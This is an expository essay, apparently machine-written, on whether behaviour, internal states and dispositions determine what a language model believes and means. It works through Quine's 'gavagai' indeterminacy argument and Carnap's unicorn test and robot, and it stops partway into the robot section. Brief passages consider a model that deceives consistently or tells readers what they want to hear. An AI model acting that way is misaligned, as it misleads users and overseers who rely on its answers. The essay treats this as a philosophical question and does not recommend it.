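# Whether behavioural evidence determines what a language model believes and means

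## What behaviour, belief and meaning are in a language model

People work out what a speaker believes and means mostly from behaviour, that is, from what the speaker says and would say in other circumstances. Philosophers have disputed since the mid-twentieth century whether this evidence is enough. W. V. Quine argued that everything a speaker says and would say fits several incompatible translations of the speaker's words, and that nothing makes any one of them the correct one. Rudolf Carnap replied that questions about merely possible cases can settle what a word means, using a robot as an example.

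The dispute now extends to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce fluent text about the world, and their users describe them as knowing things, meaning things and sometimes lying. Researchers can examine a model far more thoroughly than a human speaker. Whether this is enough to determine what a model believes or means depends partly on how models work and partly on what believing and meaning are.

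### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, it computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The Earth revolves around the". A good model assigns a high probability to "sun" and much lower ones to unrelated words. To write anything longer, up to a whole essay, a program repeatedly picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

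A language model uses the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) at every position and for texts of every length, as Baptista, Stuart and Tran explain in *Large Language Models* (2026). Training sets the parameters so that the model's probabilities match the patterns in a vast sample of text as closely as possible. Developers then usually adjust the model further to suit particular tasks or human preferences. After that the parameters ordinarily stay fixed, so a model that seems to change its mind halfway through a conversation is the same function applied to a longer input. Some newer models generate a whole block of text at once, but Baptista and colleagues describe token-by-token prediction as the dominant design.

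The probability a model gives "sun" is about which token comes next, and only indirectly about the solar system. A good model should give "Earth" a high probability after "Ptolemy taught that the sun revolves around the", but this doesn't show that it shares Ptolemy's astronomy. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) adds that the training method and the method for picking tokens affect what the output probabilities can plausibly mean. For instance, a model that developers have tuned to give answers people like no longer simply estimates how often a word follows in ordinary text.

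### Three kinds of evidence

A language model starts from the same state each time it is run on the same prompt, whereas a person who hears a question twice remembers the first time. An investigator can therefore put a thousand versions of a question to a thousand copies of the model without any answer influencing another.

Rerunning a model on the same input can produce different outputs, even with the settings that always pick the most probable token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He reported using those settings to send the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times. He got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because servers process requests in groups, and the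 size of the group changes the order in which the machine adds numbers. Rounding then gives slightly different sums. Once He fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. So it is right to treat a model as a fixed function, but a single output from a commercial service is a slightly noisy measurement of that function.

The evidence about a model comes in three kinds:

- Observed outputs are the texts that the model has actually produced.
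- Dispositions are its standing tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. They cover the outputs it would give to prompts that nobody has tried.
- Internal states are the numbers that the network computes while it processes an input, known as activations, together with its weights. Researchers can read these states, and they can also change them and watch what happens to the output.

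Behavioural evidence consists of observed outputs and dispositions. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that investigators can know almost exactly what an AI system is doing and what it would do under other conditions, unlike with a person. They can test any particular prompt, but not every prompt. With a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens and prompts of 4,096 tokens, both realistic sizes, there are $10^{16384}$ different prompts. Claims about a model's dispositions therefore always generalise from a sample, even though there is a definite answer to what the model would do in each untried case.

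Researchers often read a model's internal states by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether the text concerns cats. They change internal states through interventions, which alter the activations or weights directly. Chalmers connects the two procedures with two ideas about what makes an internal state represent something. The first is information, where a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when cats are present, and probes test for this. The second is use, where a state represents cats if it drives processing and behaviour directed at cats, and interventions test for this.

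Anthropic's researchers have both observed and manipulated a feature inside Claude 3 Sonnet. In Chalmers's account, the feature was active when the input mentioned or pictured the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. But other bridges could activate the feature too, so internal evidence needs interpreting as much as speech does. The feature might stand for the Golden Gate Bridge or for bridges of roughly that sort.

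### Content, extension and intension

The content of a sentence or belief is how it represents the world, which determines what would make it true or false. An example from Quine, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010), shows why content has to be more than the list of things that words pick out. In the example, a "cordate" is an animal with a heart, a "renate" is an animal with kidneys, and every animal with one is assumed to have the other. The two words therefore have the same extension, the set of actual things to which a word applies. Yet someone could easily not know that all cordates are renates, while "all cordates are cordates" is trivial.

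The words have different extensions in some possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could be, and the actual world is one of them. If a universe contains one animal, Rex, and the only open questions are whether Rex has a heart and whether Rex has kidneys, there are four possible worlds. The table gives each word's extension in each world.

| World | Extension of "cordate" | Extension of "renate" |
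|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ (actual): heart and kidneys | Rex | Rex |
| $w_2$: heart, no kidneys | Rex | nothing |
| $w_3$: kidneys, no heart | nothing | Rex |
| $w_4$: neither | nothing | nothing |

Each column is an intension, the function that gives a word's extension in every possible world. The two columns agree in the actual world and differ in $w_2$ and $w_3$. The idea comes from Carnap, whose "worlds" were lists containing, for every basic sentence of a language, either that sentence or its negation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Semantics*). Someone who observes only how a speaker applies the two words to actual animals will never find a difference between the words. Asking the speaker about an animal with a heart and no kidneys might reveal one, which is why dispositions matter so much to the dispute between Quine and Carnap.

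Sentences have intensions too. The intension of "Rex is a cordate" gives true in $w_1$ and $w_2$ and false in the other two worlds. On this approach, that function, or equivalently the set $\{w_1, w_2\}$, is the proposition the sentence expresses. "Rex is a renate" expresses a different proposition, $\{w_1, w_3\}$, although both sentences are in fact true.

Treating propositions as sets of possible worlds has the well-known defect that "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" are the same proposition, because both are true in every possible world. Perry points out in *Semantics, Possible-Worlds* that anyone who knows that 7 + 5 = 12 would then know every other mathematical truth. Some philosophers respond by adding impossible worlds, and others by building propositions out of parts, as sentences are built out of words. An account of a model's mathematical beliefs needs some such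 repair, since a model can get a sum right and a theorem wrong. Sets of possible worlds are adequate for beliefs about where a tower stands or which piece occupies a square.

### Belief as an attitude to a proposition

To believe that Rex is a cordate is to take the actual world to be $w_1$ or $w_2$. Wanting Rex to be a cordate and supposing it for the sake of argument are different attitudes to the same proposition. Belief comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences. Someone who gives the four worlds probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 has a credence of 0.6 that Rex is a cordate. A credence is a probability that something is the case, unlike the probability that a certain token comes next.

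Attitude matters as much as content. Chalmers notes that it makes a great difference whether an AI system believes that an earthquake has happened or has an earthquake as its goal. A readout showing only that the concept of an earthquake is active would not distinguish the belief from the goal.

Interpretationism is an influential account of what it takes to have beliefs. As *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) formulates it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. People pass this test and apples fail it, and the paper argues that some behaviour of language models passes. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the opposite side. It argues that because the link between sounds and meanings is an arbitrary convention, only speakers'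 intentions and other attitudes can fix how an expression should be interpreted. If models have no such attitudes, their sentences mean nothing, even if they look sensible.

We can investigate the content of a model's states without first settling whether they are beliefs. Chalmers proposes a broader category of attitudes that do not require a mind. In this thin sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. Rival interpretations of a model still conflict, whether we call its states beliefs or something more modest.

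There is also some doubt about what the believer is. The same weights can simulate a physicist in one conversation and a flat-earther in the next. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers assigns what he calls quasi-beliefs to an entity tied to a single conversation and its memory, not to the abstract model. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss whether the characters that models simulate have beliefs. Jonathan Birch denies that they do, arguing that several models may contribute to one character in a single conversation. Contradictory answers from two conversations count against a stable belief in the model, but they are not evidence of inconsistency if each conversation has its own believer.

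Whether a model can lie, report its aims sincerely or have preferences depends on whether its beliefs have definite contents. A lie, on the usual definition, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. If nothing fixes what a model believes, its false statements can be errors or hazards but not lies. Its statements about its own aims cannot be sincere either, since a sincere report has to match a belief. The same problem applies to preferences, because preferring one outcome to another requires some way of representing the outcomes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, observe that researchers already use the concepts of belief and desire to define and evaluate harmful behaviour, but lack a systematic way to test whether such concepts apply to models.

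### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Two contradictory interpretations of a model could both fit all the evidence. There may then be a fact about which is correct that nobody can discover, or there may be no such fact.

Underdetermination is a limit on what we can know. The evidence fits several theories, though one of them may still be true. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* gives an example from physics. Two theories assign different geometries to space but compensate with different accounts of how bodies shrink and stretch as they move, so no possible measurement could decide between them. Quine held that one such theory is still true, because the theories differ about what is going on in the world.

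Interpretation is indeterminate when several interpretations fit all the facts, including any that nobody could discover, so that nothing makes one of them the right one. For example, suppose someone prefers sun to cloud and cloud to rain, by equal steps. One interpreter scores the strength of these desires at 2, 1 and 0, and another at 30, 20 and 10. If there is no absolute scale for desire, and Chalmers sees no obvious one, then neither interpreter has missed anything about the person. Quine thought that what a language's words apply to was indeterminate in this way, and not merely hard to discover.

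His view is much more contentious than the example about desire, because it depends on which facts count. Someone might say that only behaviour and dispositions could settle what a word applies to, and that they fail to. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* raises the obvious question of whether facts about the nervous system, or causal relations between uses of the word and the things it applies to, could also settle it. A language model's counterpart to the nervous system is open to inspection. If two interpretations fit all of the model's behaviour equally well, facts about its internals might still favour one of them, which would show that behaviour had merely underdetermined the answer. If those facts favour neither, indeterminacy still does not follow immediately, since on many theories content depends partly on a system's surroundings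 and history.

New evidence can only rule out interpretations, and even in simple cases it can be hard to tell which ones each kind of evidence rules out. Suppose a model completes "The Earth revolves around the" with "sun". It may believe that the Earth revolves around the sun, it may have beliefs only about which words tend to follow which, or it may believe something else about the Earth and give the answer it expects readers to want. The output is consistent with all three. Further prompts about orbits and seasons would expose a careless deceiver, but a perfectly consistent one would answer just as a sincere believer does, and so might a good enough predictor of words. Reading or changing the model's internal states might distinguish these cases, provided that we can say which internal states would amount to which belief.

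## Quine's linguist and the word "gavagai"

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine argued that behaviour does not determine meaning. His argument begins with a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider has ever learned, without an interpreter, a dictionary or a related language to work from. The only evidence is what the speakers say and do and what is happening around them. Quine called this task radical translation. If the linguist succeeds, the result is a translation manual that pairs every sentence of the foreign language with an English sentence.

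Quine's thesis, which Brahm quotes in *On Katz and Indeterminacy of Translation*, is that linguists could write translation manuals in different ways, "all compatible with the totality of speech dispositions, yet incompatible with one another". *The intentionality of observation* explains that one way to find out what people believe and want is to work out what their words mean and then ask them. If several accounts of what their words mean are equally good, then several accounts of what they believe are too.

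### Questions, answers and stimulus meaning

A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that this means something like "Lo, a rabbit". Listening for more remarks would be a poor test of the guess, because someone who says the word for "rabbit" on seeing a white rabbit doesn't usually add the words for "white" and "animal", though they would agree to both. So the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and note whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither.

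This works only if the linguist can tell agreement from disagreement. Suppose people answer such questions with "evet" or "yok". The linguist can repeat people's remarks back to them as questions. People usually stand by what they have just said, so the answer that comes up more often is probably "yes". If the guess is wrong, the later work will go badly and the linguist will have to start again.

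Quine summed up a speaker's answers in what he called the stimulus meaning of a sentence. Its affirmative half is the set of stimulations (patterns of light on the eye, and their counterparts for the other senses) that would prompt the speaker to assent to the sentence $S$:

$$\Sigma^{+}(S) = \{\sigma : \text{for some } \sigma', \text{ the speaker would dissent from } S \text{ after } \sigma' \text{ and then assent after } \sigma\}$$

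The condition about $\sigma'$ ensures that the stimulation itself prompts the answer. A speaker may say yes all day to a sentence meaning that someone is away tracking a giraffe, whatever is in view. The negative half is defined the same way, with assent and dissent swapped, and the stimulus meaning is the pair of the two sets. Quine used stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would get the same answer as a real one.

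Quine's definition of stimulus meaning covers what a speaker would say as well as what they have said. One of his examples is a boy who has just learned that "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" apply to the same American coins, which have an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. If someone showed him a doctored coin with the head on the front and something else on the back, he would take it for an Indian nickel but not a buffalo nickel. The two phrases therefore have different stimulus meanings for him, even if nobody ever shows him such a coin. An expert who would dismiss the coin as a fake uses the phrases alike. Quine grants the linguist all the answers, including those to questions that nobody will ever ask, so it is not enough to object that the linguist has asked too few questions.

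Some sentences are easier to match in this way than others. Even "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" may not match exactly, because local people might say "Gavagai" at a movement in the grass when they recognise a fly that lives around rabbits, while the linguist sees only grass. "Bachelor" is much harder to match. Which faces prompt a yes depends on whom the speaker knows, so its stimulus meaning can differ greatly between two English speakers. Quine called a sentence an observation sentence if its stimulus meaning varies little from speaker to speaker. "Red" is an excellent example and "Rabbit" a good one, and translation starts from sentences like these.

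Quine later stopped comparing stimulations between people, since no two people share nerve endings and it seemed odd that anatomy should matter. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1992), he has the linguist imagine being in the speaker's position, and he judges a translation manual by how smoothly conversation and negotiation go. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, objects that usefulness is a poor test of correctness. He imagines a program that translates German perfectly, except that it puts "It is not the case that" in front of every English sentence. The program would be worth a lot of money, since a secretary could delete the extra words, but every sentence it produced would contradict the original.

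The linguist can also identify some logical words. An expression means "not" if adding it turns short sentences that people accept into ones they reject, and ones they reject into ones they accept. It means "and" if people accept the compound exactly when they accept both parts. Similar questioning reveals which sentences a speaker accepts whatever happens, and which pairs of sentences always get the same answer from that speaker. Quine thought that up to this point the linguist is making ordinary guesses that can be right or wrong.

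### How three translations survive

To translate the rest of the language, the linguist has to divide sentences into words and pair these with English words and constructions. Quine called the pairings analytical hypotheses. The linguist needs them because a language has infinitely many possible sentences, and nobody can check each one against the speaker's surroundings.

As a whole sentence, "Gavagai" reports that a rabbit is there. As a word, it might apply to rabbits, rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life) or undetached rabbit parts. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, so "Rabbit", "Rabbit stage" and "Undetached rabbit part" have the same stimulus meaning. Pointing doesn't settle which one the word applies to, because anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at a stage of it and at a part of it.

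The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains why Quine thinks questions about identity can't settle whether "gavagai" applies to rabbits or to their parts. Suppose the linguist points at a rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and asks "Is this gavagai the same as that one?" A yes would rule out parts, because an ear is not a foot, but only if the linguist has translated "is the same as" correctly. If the foreign phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker's yes is true of the ear and the foot. Counting gavagais doesn't settle the question either, because the plural can be retranslated in a similar way.

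| | Rabbit manual | Stage manual | Part manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "gavagai" | rabbit | rabbit stage | undetached rabbit part |
| The phrase for "is the same as" | is the same as | is a stage of the same animal as | is a part of the same animal as |
| The plural | more than one | stages of more than one animal | parts of more than one animal |
| Ear, then foot, of one rabbit. "Same gavagai?" "Yes." | It is one rabbit: true | They are stages of one animal: true | They are parts of one animal: true |
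| Two rabbits. "Same gavagai?" "No." | They are two rabbits: true | The stages belong to different animals: true | The parts belong to different animals: true |
| One rabbit in view. "Gavagais?" (plural) "No." | There is only one rabbit: true | All the stages are of one animal: true | All the parts are of one animal: true |

Once the linguist has settled on translations of "same" and the plural, questions like these do decide what "gavagai" applies to, but the evidence didn't force those translations. In practice any linguist would choose the rabbit manual, because English has a short everyday word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages, and it is natural to expect other people to be similar. Quine didn't object to this choice, but he insisted that the expectation comes from the linguist and not from the language being translated.

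### From words and from theories

In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) complained that people mistook the rabbit example for the foundation of his doctrine and hoped to refute it by solving the example. "Gavagai" is true in exactly the same situations on all three manuals, so its translation as a sentence is settled, but the reference of a word inside it remains open.

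Quine's real-life example of this is the Japanese classifier, a word that accompanies a numeral when people count. In a phrase for "five oxen", the classifier for animals can be read as part of the numeral, with the noun meaning "ox". It can also be read with the noun, which then means something like "cattle", making the phrase "five head of cattle". Both readings give the whole phrase the same meaning, though they differ over what the noun applies to.

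One way to argue that translations of a whole sentence can really conflict is to start from the fact that the reference of its words is left open. Quine called this "pressing from below". Gilbert Harman's example uses numbers, which mathematicians can define as sets in more than one way. On John von Neumann's definition, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so $5 = \{0,1,2,3,4\}$ and "3 is a member of 5" is true. On Ernst Zermelo's definition, each number has only its predecessor as a member, so $5 = \{4\}$ and the sentence is false. Both definitions give the right arithmetic. But as Harman recognised, nobody outside set theory asks whether 3 is a member of 5, so the definitions conflict only over a sentence that had no ordinary meaning.

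Quine's preferred argument presses "from above", starting with physics. Many philosophers agree that two physical theories could contradict each other and still fit every possible observation, as the two theories with different geometries of space do. In the argument, A and B are such a pair, and the linguist, who accepts A, has to translate the work of a foreign physicist.

The linguist starts by translating the physicist's observation sentences. A and B imply the same observations, so neither correct translations of these sentences nor the physicist's reactions to new experimental results will show which theory the physicist believes. Asking the physicist won't help either, because the linguist would have to translate the answers. Simplicity might decide between the two translation manuals, but each could be awkward in different places and about equally good overall. The linguist would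 then end up with whichever manual came to mind first.

How much this proves depends on how much of physics observation leaves unsettled. Someone who thinks it leaves only the most speculative theories unsettled need accept indeterminacy only in translating those theories. Quine thought it also leaves the ordinary properties of ordinary objects unsettled. Brahm describes another of Quine's arguments, which doesn't use rival theories of physics. It assumes that the meaning of a sentence is the experience that would confirm or refute it, and that experience tests theories only as wholes. A single theoretical sentence then has no such experience of its own, so there is nothing for a translation of it to preserve.

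Quine never produced two complete rival manuals, and he thought that nobody would, since it would mean decoding the same unknown language twice. He found plausible an artificial example by Levy, based on measurement in non-standard geometries. He was less impressed by one of Massey's, in which every sentence translates as its negation and every assertion counts as a denial, so that the two changes cancel out. Bostrom concluded in 1995 that nobody had given a good argument for or against the thesis, and that there is probably not very much indeterminacy. The lack of a worked-out pair of manuals for a natural language is a real weakness. The table above covers only one noun and a few constructions, and it is much harder to keep making such adjustments than to believe that they could continue indefinitely.

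### Why the brain would not help

Quine denied that the choice between the manuals depends on hidden facts that brain science might uncover. He argued that we can expect a physical difference behind every genuine difference between states of mind, but not behind every distinction we can phrase in ordinary talk about minds. He doubted that "the foreigner believes A and not B" marks a genuine difference.

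Part of his reason was that children learn to speak from what others visibly do, and others correct them on the same basis. Quine compared speakers of a language, who share outward behaviour, to bushes trimmed to the same shape whose twigs and branches grow differently inside. He also considered someone who speaks both languages and has a brain mechanism linking "gavagai" to "rabbit". The mechanism would show that this person uses the rabbit manual, but another bilingual might have a mechanism for a rival manual. The two would speak each language in the same way and differ only when they translate.

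Quine's bush analogy shows that meaning rabbits requires no particular wiring, but wiring may still matter. Different mechanisms might all track whole animals over time, and this could be what makes them mechanisms for thinking about rabbits. Quine would have to answer that tracking rabbits is also tracking their stages and parts, so describing the mechanism raises the problem of the three manuals again. That is a serious answer for rabbits and their parts, which always occur together, but it is less convincing when two interpretations require different mechanisms.

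### Chomsky, Evans and Searle

Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that Quine had discovered nothing special about meaning. He argued that evidence never singles out one theory in any science, yet nobody concludes from this that there is no fact of the matter about trees. He saw no reason to treat a linguist's theory of a language differently.

Quine replied that the gap remains in translation even after physics has closed it everywhere else. Suppose we accept one theory of nature as true, including what it says about brains. In a passage that Brahm quotes, Quine holds that the choice between manuals stays open even given "the totality of truths, known and unknown, observable and unobservable, past and future". In the terms of *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, rival physical theories can be empirically equivalent, meaning that they fit the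 same possible evidence, and still disagree about how physical states are arranged. Rival manuals are both empirically and physically equivalent, meaning that they also fit the same arrangements of physical states.

This answers the charge that Quine overlooked the difference between underdetermination and indeterminacy, but it does not show that translation is indeterminate. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, explains why Quine was so confident that it is. For Quine, saying that someone's word refers to rabbits only means that pairing it with our word "rabbit" belongs to a manual that fits their behaviour. On this view, if two manuals fit equally well, there is no further relation between word and object that could make one of them right. But Chomsky has no reason to accept this account of reference. Robert Kirk made a similar objection to Quine's "argument from above" in 1986. According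 to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that rival physical theories yield indeterminacy only if correct translation requires nothing more than matching observation sentences, and that anyone who grants this has already granted the conclusion.

Gareth Evans attacked the rabbit example itself in "Identity and Predication" (1975) by asking how words combine. Suppose the linguist knows a word that people use of white things and asks "White gavagai?" in front of a brown rabbit with one white foot, and the speaker says no. If "gavagai" applied to undetached rabbit parts and the other word simply meant "white", the speaker should have said yes, because the white foot is a rabbit part in plain view. Quine noticed the same feature of English. For "blue pebble" to apply, the blue has to cover the pebble, so the presence of something blue and a pebble isn't enough.

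So the simplest version of the part manual is false, and its defender has to change the translation of "white" too. One option is "belonging to a white animal". This gives the right answer for the brown rabbit but fails for pebbles, which aren't animals. A more general rule translates any phrase that standardly means "white so-and-so" as "undetached part of a white so-and-so". Christopher Hookway argued in 1988 that such alternatives are always available, however odd or complicated, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what would prevent us from ascribing them to the speaker.

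One answer is that the general rule first finds the ordinary translation and then adds "undetached part of". Someone who understood the language that way would do everything the ordinary speaker does, plus an extra step that never affects what they say. If a theory of meaning should explain how people understand phrases they have never heard before, this counts heavily in favour of the rabbit manual. Quine would call it a practical reason for choosing a manual. Given a hint that one manual works out more naturally, he asks whether it shows that the others were never open or merely helps us choose, and he dismisses the question as unreal. But the question seems real if how speakers work out phrases is a fact about them.

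John Searle argued in 1987 that when he says "rabbit", he knows he means rabbits and not rabbit stages or rabbit parts. He concluded that any argument implying there is no such difference must have a false premise, and he blamed the assumption that only publicly observable behaviour matters. Simon Blackburn and Hans-Johann Glock made related objections. Our thoughts are usually about whatever our words are about, and Nimtz (2005) argues that if reference is indeterminate, then thought is too, and we cannot think about any specific region of the world.

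Quine agreed that his thesis follows from his behaviourism but denied that this refutes behaviourism. He thought linguists have no choice but to be behaviourists, because everyone learns their language by watching and listening to others. He also said that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. George argues that this is consistent with his thesis. For an English speaker, "'rabbit' refers to rabbits" is trivial, and knowing how to use the words is enough to see that it is true, without introspection. Substantial questions about reference arise only for other people's words, including those of a neighbour who speaks exactly as we do.

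This clears Quine of contradicting himself, but I doubt many people on Searle's side will be satisfied.

 

The neighbour can say the same trivial thing, and so could a speaker to whom the part manual really applied. Searle thought he knew something that distinguishes him from such a speaker, but on Quine's view there is no such fact to know. Which of them is right depends largely on the premise that observable behaviour is the only evidence about meaning and the only constraint on it. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) identifies this premise as the source of all these conclusions.

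### A language model in the speaker's place

Much of Quine's set-up carries over if we replace the speaker with a language model. Prompts take the place of stimulations, and the answers "Yes" and "No" take the place of assent and dissent. The affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence $S$ becomes a set of contexts $c$:

$$\Sigma^{+}(S) = \{c : P(\text{Yes} \mid c, S?) > P(\text{No} \mid c, S?)\}$$

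Such a set is an idealisation for a human speaker, but anyone who can run a model with fixed weights can compute whether a given context belongs to the model's set. Quine suggested using reaction times to measure how doubtful an answer is, and a model's answers can be graded directly by their probabilities. Nobody can try every context, but this doesn't affect Quine's argument, which assumes from the start that the linguist has the complete set.

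Quine noted that a bystander who points and says "Gavagai" can prompt a speaker to assent without a proper look at the animal. Every prompt to a text-only model is like the bystander's remark, since it consists of words. Such a model therefore has no observation sentences in Quine's sense, and a translator has to rely on analytical hypotheses from the start. A model that also takes images is closer to the original case, because we can show it a photograph and ask "Rabbit?" Two such models can also receive the same image file, which avoids the problem of matching nerve endings that led Quine to give up comparing stimulations between speakers. But a photograph of a rabbit also shows a rabbit stage and undetached rabbit parts, so the model's answer doesn't settle which of these "rabbit" refers to.

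Assent is hard to define. George argues that Quine never managed it, because assent has to be publicly observable and so cannot be inner agreement. With a model, we can stipulate that the output "Yes" is assent. But suppose a user has told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth, and it says yes to "Is the Earth flat?" It could be saying something false in ordinary English, or something true in a code that reverses "yes" and "no". The answers alone don't determine which reading is correct, although the model would be a candidate for lying only on the first.

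Taking a model's English at face value is a form of translation, using a manual that pairs each sentence with itself. People don't usually notice that they are translating, because the model writes English. Quine called this homophonic translation and recommended it for our neighbours because it works so well. He also pointed out that we could construct a perverse manual from English to English by translating into the foreign language with one manual and back with another. Any perverse manual that fits everything an English speaker would say also fits a model with the same dispositions.

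A language model's sentences have a rival translation that seems less perverse than rabbit parts: perhaps "Rabbits eat grass" means only that well-informed writing says that rabbits eat grass. Asking the model whether it means that this is true or only that people write it would not settle the question. If it answers "It is true", the rival manual translates the answer as "Well-informed writing says that it is true", just as the rabbit manuals retranslate "is the same as". Unlike the three rabbit manuals, though, these two can disagree about whether a sentence is true, since well-informed writing is sometimes wrong. The rival manual also has some difficulty with what a model says about a photograph that nobody has ever described, because "well-informed writing" then has to include what somebody would write about it.

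Asking the model what it means cannot settle the matter. If it outputs "By 'rabbit' I mean whole rabbits, not parts of them", a defender of the part manual can retranslate "whole", "parts" and "mean" too. The model's own translations don't settle it either, because translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" only shows which words it pairs, as with Quine's bilingual. Searle could object that he knew what he meant, and invite readers to consult their own knowledge of what they mean. Nobody else can consult a model's point of view in this way, if it has one. Its reports about itself are further outputs, and Quine counted all of those among the dispositions that every manual has to fit.

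## Carnap's unicorn test and his robot

Quine's attack on translation grew out of his argument in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that nobody had clearly explained what makes two words synonymous or what makes a sentence analytic (true because of what its words mean). Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, set out to give an explanation that a field linguist could use. He proposed that the linguist ask speakers about possible things as well as actual ones. He also described a robot whose answers an investigator could learn by questioning it in the same way or calculate from its blueprint.

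### Two dictionary entries for "Pferd"

The linguist in Carnap's example studies the German of one man, Karl, by showing him various animals. Karl applies "Hund" (dog) to some, refuses it to others and can't decide about the rest. The more animals he can't decide about, the vaguer the word is for him. The linguist may misjudge an answer, or generalise wrongly to animals that Karl hasn't seen, but every empirical science has the same risks. Even Quine accepted that linguists can determine a word's extension this way.

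Suppose two linguists agree on which actual animals Karl would call "Pferd". One writes "horse" in the dictionary, and the other writes "horse or unicorn". There are no unicorns, so both entries have the same extension, and nothing Karl says about an actual animal could favour one over the other. Carnap took Quine to think that the linguists may choose as they please, with "nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about".

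Carnap's answer was to ask Karl about a unicorn. The linguist can describe one in German as a thing like a horse but with a single horn in the middle of its forehead, point to a horse and describe the change, or show a picture. If Karl is willing to call such a thing a "Pferd", his answer supports the entry "horse or unicorn", and if he isn't, it supports "horse". The two entries are therefore rival hypotheses about Karl that his behaviour can test.

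The linguist can do this without a German word for "possible", by describing the case and leaving open whether anything fits the description. This helps Carnap, because Quine was suspicious of definitions of synonymy that rely on necessity. In *Replies*, Quine recalled his verdict that such a definition is "not flatly circular, but something like it". Carnap also considered the objection that ordinary people won't discuss things that don't exist. He wrote that the linguist could always lie and report having seen a unicorn, but that people already answer such questions when they talk about plans, dreams and fairy tales.

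His other example is a dictionary that translates "Einhorn" (unicorn) as "goblin" and "Kobold" (goblin) as "unicorn". Neither word applies to anything, so the swapped entries fit every actual thing as well as the usual ones do. Carnap doubted that any linguist would accept them, and asked whether someone who had picked up both languages in daily life would. If only extensions counted, all words for nonexistent things would be interchangeable, which is hard to believe because fairy tales describe unicorns and goblins differently.

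### Cases that Karl has never considered

Questions about possible cases also reveal another kind of vagueness. Almost nothing alive today is a borderline case of "Mensch" (human being). But if the linguist describes creatures halfway between a human and a dog, or a human and a hawk, Karl will often have no answer, because he has never needed one. Carnap called this intensional vagueness and concluded that Karl does not completely understand his own word.

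Carnap had used a similar example against Quine in a note of February 1952. *Dear Carnap, Dear Van* includes the note alongside the two philosophers' letters. Quine had said that he couldn't tell whether "Everything green is extended" is analytic, and he blamed the word "analytic". Carnap thought the difficulty came from "green", because nobody had decided whether the word applies to a single point of space and time. He compared this to the question of whether "mouse" applies to green animals that are exactly like mice but as large as cats, which was also undecided.

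This limits what Carnap can claim. On his account, a predicate $Q$ has a meaning for a speaker $X$ because $X$ is disposed to apply it under certain conditions. Allowing for vagueness, there are two conditions, $F_1$ and $F_2$:

$$X \text{ affirms } Q \text{ of } y \iff y \text{ has } F_1, \qquad X \text{ denies } Q \text{ of } y \iff y \text{ has } F_2$$

If a thing has neither property, Karl's dispositions don't determine whether the word applies to it. So some indeterminacy remains, but it is much milder than Quine's, because it affects only odd cases and people can remove it by deciding whether the word applies in those cases. Carnap thought scientists do this all the time. For example, old chemistry books listed many properties of water without indicating which were essential, and later chemists made its molecular formula the definition.

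### How the robot works

Carnap distinguished two ways to find out whether something has a disposition. To learn how fast a car can accelerate from ten miles per hour, we can drive it and see, or we can study the engine and calculate. He called the first method behaviouristic and the second structure analysis. Nobody in 1955 knew enough about the nervous system to use structure analysis on Karl, so Carnap imagined a robot whose blueprint the investigator has.

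The robot has three input organs:

- Input A is an organ of sight, to which the investigator presents an object.
- Input B takes a description of a kind of object, written in the robot's own language, for instance on a punched card.
- Input C takes a predicate.

The investigator uses C with either A or B, never both. With A, the investigator asks whether the predicate at C applies to the object at A. With B, the investigator asks whether it applies to anything that fits the description at B. The robot can answer yes or no, or abstain, for example when the description contains too little information.

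An investigator who relies on questioning begins by presenting objects at A, much as the linguist begins by pointing. Once some of the robot's words have tentative interpretations, the investigator can use them to write descriptions for B, leaving out the predicate under test. These descriptions allow the investigator to question the robot about unicorns.

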